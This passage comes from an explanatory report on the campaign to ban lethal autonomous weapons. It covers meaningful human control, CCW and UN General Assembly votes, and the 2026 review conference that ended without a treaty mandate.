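- **Technology:** the weapon behaves predictably, keeps the operator informed and allows someone to intervene.
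- **Operation:** limits apply to where the weapon works, for how long and against what.

None of these is sufficient alone, and the paper left states to decide which to require. Horowitz and Macdonald had already objected that such language only moves the dispute from defining the weapon to defining "meaningful". Docherty replied that law often uses phrases like this. Courts can hold commanders responsible for troops under their "effective command and control", for example, and the meaning of such phrases becomes clearer over time. That is a fair defence of the phrase as law, but it is less reassuring for a government that wants to know before signing which weapons it may keep.

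The treaty would apply to the Phalanx missile-defence gun, for example, because its sensors determine what it attacks and when. The gun operates within tight limits in a fairly controlled setting, and a person can override it, so its design does not rule out meaningful human control. It also fires at missiles rather than people. It would therefore be regulated, not prohibited, and its crew would have to understand how it works and where they are using it. Docherty thought the final treaty would be unlikely to restrict such systems. But if engineers reprogrammed the gun to recognise and shoot people in small boats, the treaty would ban it, even with a sailor supervising.

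This gives Jenks the explanation that Wareham did not. His Patriot example also raises a problem, because a weapon can kill people without being designed to detect them. A system built to recognise tanks would kill the crew inside, yet the campaign's wording seems to put it in the regulated tier.

The change widened the campaign's aims in some ways but gave up the simplicity of the landmine demand. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* would ban weapons that target people even when a human has control, which goes further than the original objection to machines acting alone. The campaign also argues that a full ban would cover less, because it would leave the remaining autonomous weapons without rules. But a government can accept the two-tier approach in principle and then argue for years about which weapons go in which tier.

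### What became of "preemptive"?

In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The campaign's broader definition made such statements harder to defend, because a treaty covering every weapon that uses sensors to select targets would apply to systems navies had used for decades. Campaigners could still say that the worst kinds were yet to come. Some time after November 2023, the campaign still said on its FAQ page that there had been no verified use of weapons that chose their targets, and the time and place of attack, without human approval.

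By 2026 that had changed. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June, called the weapons "already a reality" and said that the aim was not to ban them all. Two months later, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) said that armed forces were deploying them, for example in Ukraine. The campaign's brief argued that states still had time to impose limits, but it did not use the word "preemptive".

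The ICRC still cites the blinding-laser protocol, but now stresses that states acted before use became widespread. Acting early now means acting before the weapons spread, a more realistic goal but a harder one to achieve. One of Crootof's twelve conditions for a successful ban was that no armed force had yet adopted the weapon.

### Why stay in the CCW?

The landmine and cluster-munition campaigns each left the CCW after one failed review conference, but the killer robots campaign was still there after two, in 2016 and 2021. Carpenter explained in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* that campaigners never expected to persuade the states that could veto a treaty. They used the meetings to find allies among diplomats, test their arguments and build friendships until some government was ready to host talks elsewhere.

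She gave three reasons why this had taken longer than before. The pandemic had disrupted the informal meetings where much of the persuading happens. Campaigners were seeking a preemptive ban without the support of a great power. They also disagreed among themselves about what was wrong with the weapons, and whether to oppose all of them or only those that target people.

The lack of a powerful sponsor is a more convincing explanation for why they stayed in the CCW after 2016 than the pandemic, which came too late to explain it. Carpenter credits Russia with much of the impetus for earlier preemptive bans, while Rosert and Sauer emphasise the United States' change of mind on blinding lasers. In both accounts, a great power helped. The campaign also still had no government willing to lead. About 30 states supported a ban in 2020, which Rosert and Sauer considered too few for a move out of the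 CCW. But only 25 had backed a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway took that issue out of the CCW in 2006, so the lack of a government to lead probably mattered more than the number of supporters.

By 2022 Human Rights Watch had lost patience with the CCW. It argued that a new process would have what the CCW lacked: a shared purpose, votes, deadlines and secure access for NGOs. That March, Russia had refused to accept the agenda for a five-day CCW meeting. The dispute took up two days, and the rest of the meeting had to be held informally. In July, Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on a draft report. Human Rights Watch suggested either an independent process or one begun by the UN General Assembly, where states had started the process that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States adopted that treaty by a vote, even though one voted against it and another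 abstained.

The case for staying in the CCW is that it includes the states most likely to build autonomous weapons. They could ignore a treaty made elsewhere, though they can also block one within the CCW. In its August 2026 brief, Stop Killer Robots proposed a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of at least 65 parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. By then 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW group's draft text. The campaign added that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. A majority could use Article 8 to open negotiations over the objections of Russia or the United States, but could not make either accept the result.

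## What has the campaign won and lost?

The campaign helped put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda and keep them there for more than a decade, but by the end of November 2026 states had still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### The first talks in Geneva

The CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons from 13 to 16 May 2014, about a year after the campaign's launch. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban, but the meeting was informal and could not decide anything. Securing the meeting was a quick success for a new coalition. The campaign shares the credit with a French diplomat, who steered the proposal through the CCW and then chaired the talks, and with Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, who in 2013 urged states to suspend development of the weapons while they worked out rules.

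Two more informal meetings followed. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference agreed to create a Group of Governmental Experts, which would report to the CCW's member states. The group's first session, planned for August 2017, was cancelled because some states had not paid their dues, and the group met that November.

The group gave campaigners a regular forum, but it too worked by consensus. In 2018 the campaign counted 26 states in favour of a ban, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. China was open to banning the use of these weapons but not their development, while Russia supported only a non-binding agreement. The following year the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, which did not require any state to give up a weapon. They include that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

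### Scientists, Google's staff and a prize

The open letter of July 2015 gave the campaign its most famous supporters, among them Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, released the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and the campaign did not organise it. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which was narrower than the campaign's demand because it left out defensive systems. But Article 36, one of the campaign's founders, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" two years earlier, so the campaign can claim some influence on the wording.

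The campaign's best-known success with a company came in 2018 and was mostly due to the company's own staff. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and some resigned. ICRAC, another of the campaign's founders, organised a letter of support from academics. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons. Maven analysed images for people to act on, so it was not a killer robot, but the promise covered autonomous weapons too.

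Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google needed nobody's consent to change its principles, and campaigners object that states could abandon voluntary rules in the same way.

In 2020 the campaign won the Ypres Peace Prize, which the Belgian city of Ypres awards after a vote by young people. Ypres suffered some of the first large gas attacks of the First World War, which connects the prize to banning weapons. The prize brought the campaign recognition, but there is no sign that it changed any government's position.

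### The failure of December 2021

The campaign hoped the CCW's Sixth Review Conference would agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it did not. Shortly before the conference, the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. India, Israel and Russia also opposed treaty negotiations. The conference instead continued the discussions that states had first agreed to eight years earlier, giving the expert group ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

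### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over any state's objection. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. A year later, Austria led the drafting of the first UN resolution on the subject, which Stop Killer Robots said built on the joint statement. The campaign had lobbied for such a step, but governments wrote the resolution and secured the votes for it.

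All UN members can vote twice on such a resolution, first in the committee and then, usually in December, in the full Assembly. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | No result reported by 4 December |

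Support was very broad from the start and has barely changed since. In committee, 164 states voted yes in 2023 and 161 in 2024. The numbers are easy to misread as rapid growth if the two stages are mixed, because *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* compares the full Assembly's 166 votes in 2024 with the 152 that Human Rights Watch reported for 2023. The same post explains that the increase from 161 to 166 in 2024 came from five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded yes votes only at the second stage.

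The opposition changed more. India and Russia voted against the first resolution. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 resolution. The United States voted for both, then joined Russia in voting against the 2025 resolution. It also switched from yes to no on a separate resolution about military AI, which it said risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

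In 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) shows that the full Assembly was adopting other disarmament texts in early December.

None of these votes obliges a state to restrict its weapons. Computer Weekly noted in 2023 that only Security Council resolutions are binding. But the Assembly can order reports and meetings. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the report drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries. In 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York, which included states outside the CCW.

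The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was modest. The Assembly asked CCW members to work towards finishing the text that the expert group was considering, "with a view to future negotiations", and put the subject on its agenda for 2026. It only "noted" the Secretary-General's call for a treaty. It did not open negotiations, set a deadline or ask anyone to stop developing the weapons.

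Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained in a statement to the CCW that opponents had kept the Assembly from starting treaty negotiations that year and had, for the time being, confined formal work to the CCW. Supporters had enough votes to pass a resolution without those opponents, but they chose to leave the main work in the CCW, where the opponents held a veto.

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The call matched the campaign's aims and gave it a date to use in lobbying, but did not bind any government. ThePrint reported that during 2026 the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that, realistically, states would miss the deadline. By the November review conference, supporters hoped only to start negotiations that year.

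### The Seventh Review Conference

States had more to work with in 2026 than in 2021 because they had a "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain, which in den Bosch had been revising since 2024. The expert group ended its work in early September with a report that Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a Geneva organisation that supports a treaty, called heavily watered down. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the report, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

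The review conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November. Arete News (2026) reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* that Russia refused to accept the agenda on the first morning, in a dispute over observers' rights. Russia objected in particular to the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates met informally all week to get around the veto, and observers were excluded.

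The United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) reported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year, as the campaign had also asked. About a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, while a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028.

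Russia and the United States resisted. Two EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did too, according to a Politico report summarised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules, and Germany preferred the vaguer "international instrument" to a protocol.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument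 without that presumption.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft contained a request that states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

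Under the final decision, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. Only afterwards will states decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Any CCW member can therefore object to the text during drafting, and later to making it binding.

Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted. That is mostly right, but the United States had asked for five years and for voluntary guidelines only, and got neither. The new mandate is also a small advance, because it is to produce the instrument itself, while the old one was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". It was still a defeat by the campaign's own standard, because Stop Killer Robots had said in August that nothing less than a move to treaty negotiations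 would be acceptable in 2026.

### How many states want a treaty?

In the autumn of 2026, news reports and campaigners used several totals that measured different things. The September figure of 76 comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project. It counted states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 70 of them members of the CCW. Some had not explicitly supported a binding treaty.

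That number had grown quickly, from 46 at the end of 2025. Much of the increase came in March 2026, when 26 countries expressed support for the first time and the CCW's African members made a joint statement. Brazil organised another joint statement in September, backed by 47 countries. The campaign can take some credit for encouraging governments to declare their positions, but diplomats assembled these groups.

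The count of 98 states dates from halfway through the review conference. The campaign's headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST described the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is weaker. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the Guardian put the number of states pushing for a new law at more than 100.

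The campaign also counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a treaty, in any forum, since its monitoring began. The CCW has only 128 members, so at least two of the 130 have no vote there.

The September count included 70 CCW members, more than the 65 needed to use Article 8, the campaign's proposed way around the veto. But a state willing to negotiate by consensus may not want to force a conference on Russia and the United States. The concessions on the last night suggest that even some leading supporters preferred a weak agreement to an open break.

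### Reactions, and whether to leave

The campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate" in a statement quoted by ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Van Rooijen said armed forces were already deploying the technology, so delay put civilians at risk. The ICRC said it regretted that states had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules, and repeated its call for such rules.

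Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", and the Swiss government pointed out that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate unattainable. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less favourably. Other negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. This last defence is more about the CCW than about autonomous weapons, and a campaign that wants a treaty has less reason to care whether the CCW survives.

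The Future of Life Institute wanted states to give up on the CCW. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also thought serious states would now have to go elsewhere. Rauf expected them to wait. He thought a separate process, like the one Norway started for cluster munitions, would depend on what the CCW produces by 2028 and on whether treaty supporters are willing to leave if it produces little.

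The campaign itself does not appear to have decided. Its August brief allowed for either course, and the campaign had not announced a move by early December.

### What armed forces did in the meantime

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The report was an early challenge to campaigners' claim that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but the panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself.

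By 2026 reports that autonomous weapons had been used were more common, but accounts differed on how widely. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) mentioned growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Stanciuc wrote that campaigners believed the weapons had been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza. Tegmark went furthest, saying that "slaughterbots" were already killing civilians. According to activists cited in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, armed drones able to strike independently had been used in select cases but not widely deployed.

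Many of the drone attacks that diplomats heard about in Geneva did not involve autonomous weapons. NPR cited a UN finding that drones had caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but described the drones in Sudan, Ukraine and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with people still in control. The deaths show how much harm cheap armed drones can do, but not how often machines choose their own targets. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not have prevented those deaths.

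Militaries are also reorganising to make more use of autonomy. In October 2026, a month before the review conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, Stanciuc reported. The command suggests that the Pentagon expects autonomous systems to be a lasting part of how it fights, though it does not show that the United States has removed people from decisions to kill. Until at least 2028, the only international law that constrains such systems is likely to be the general law that applies to every weapon.
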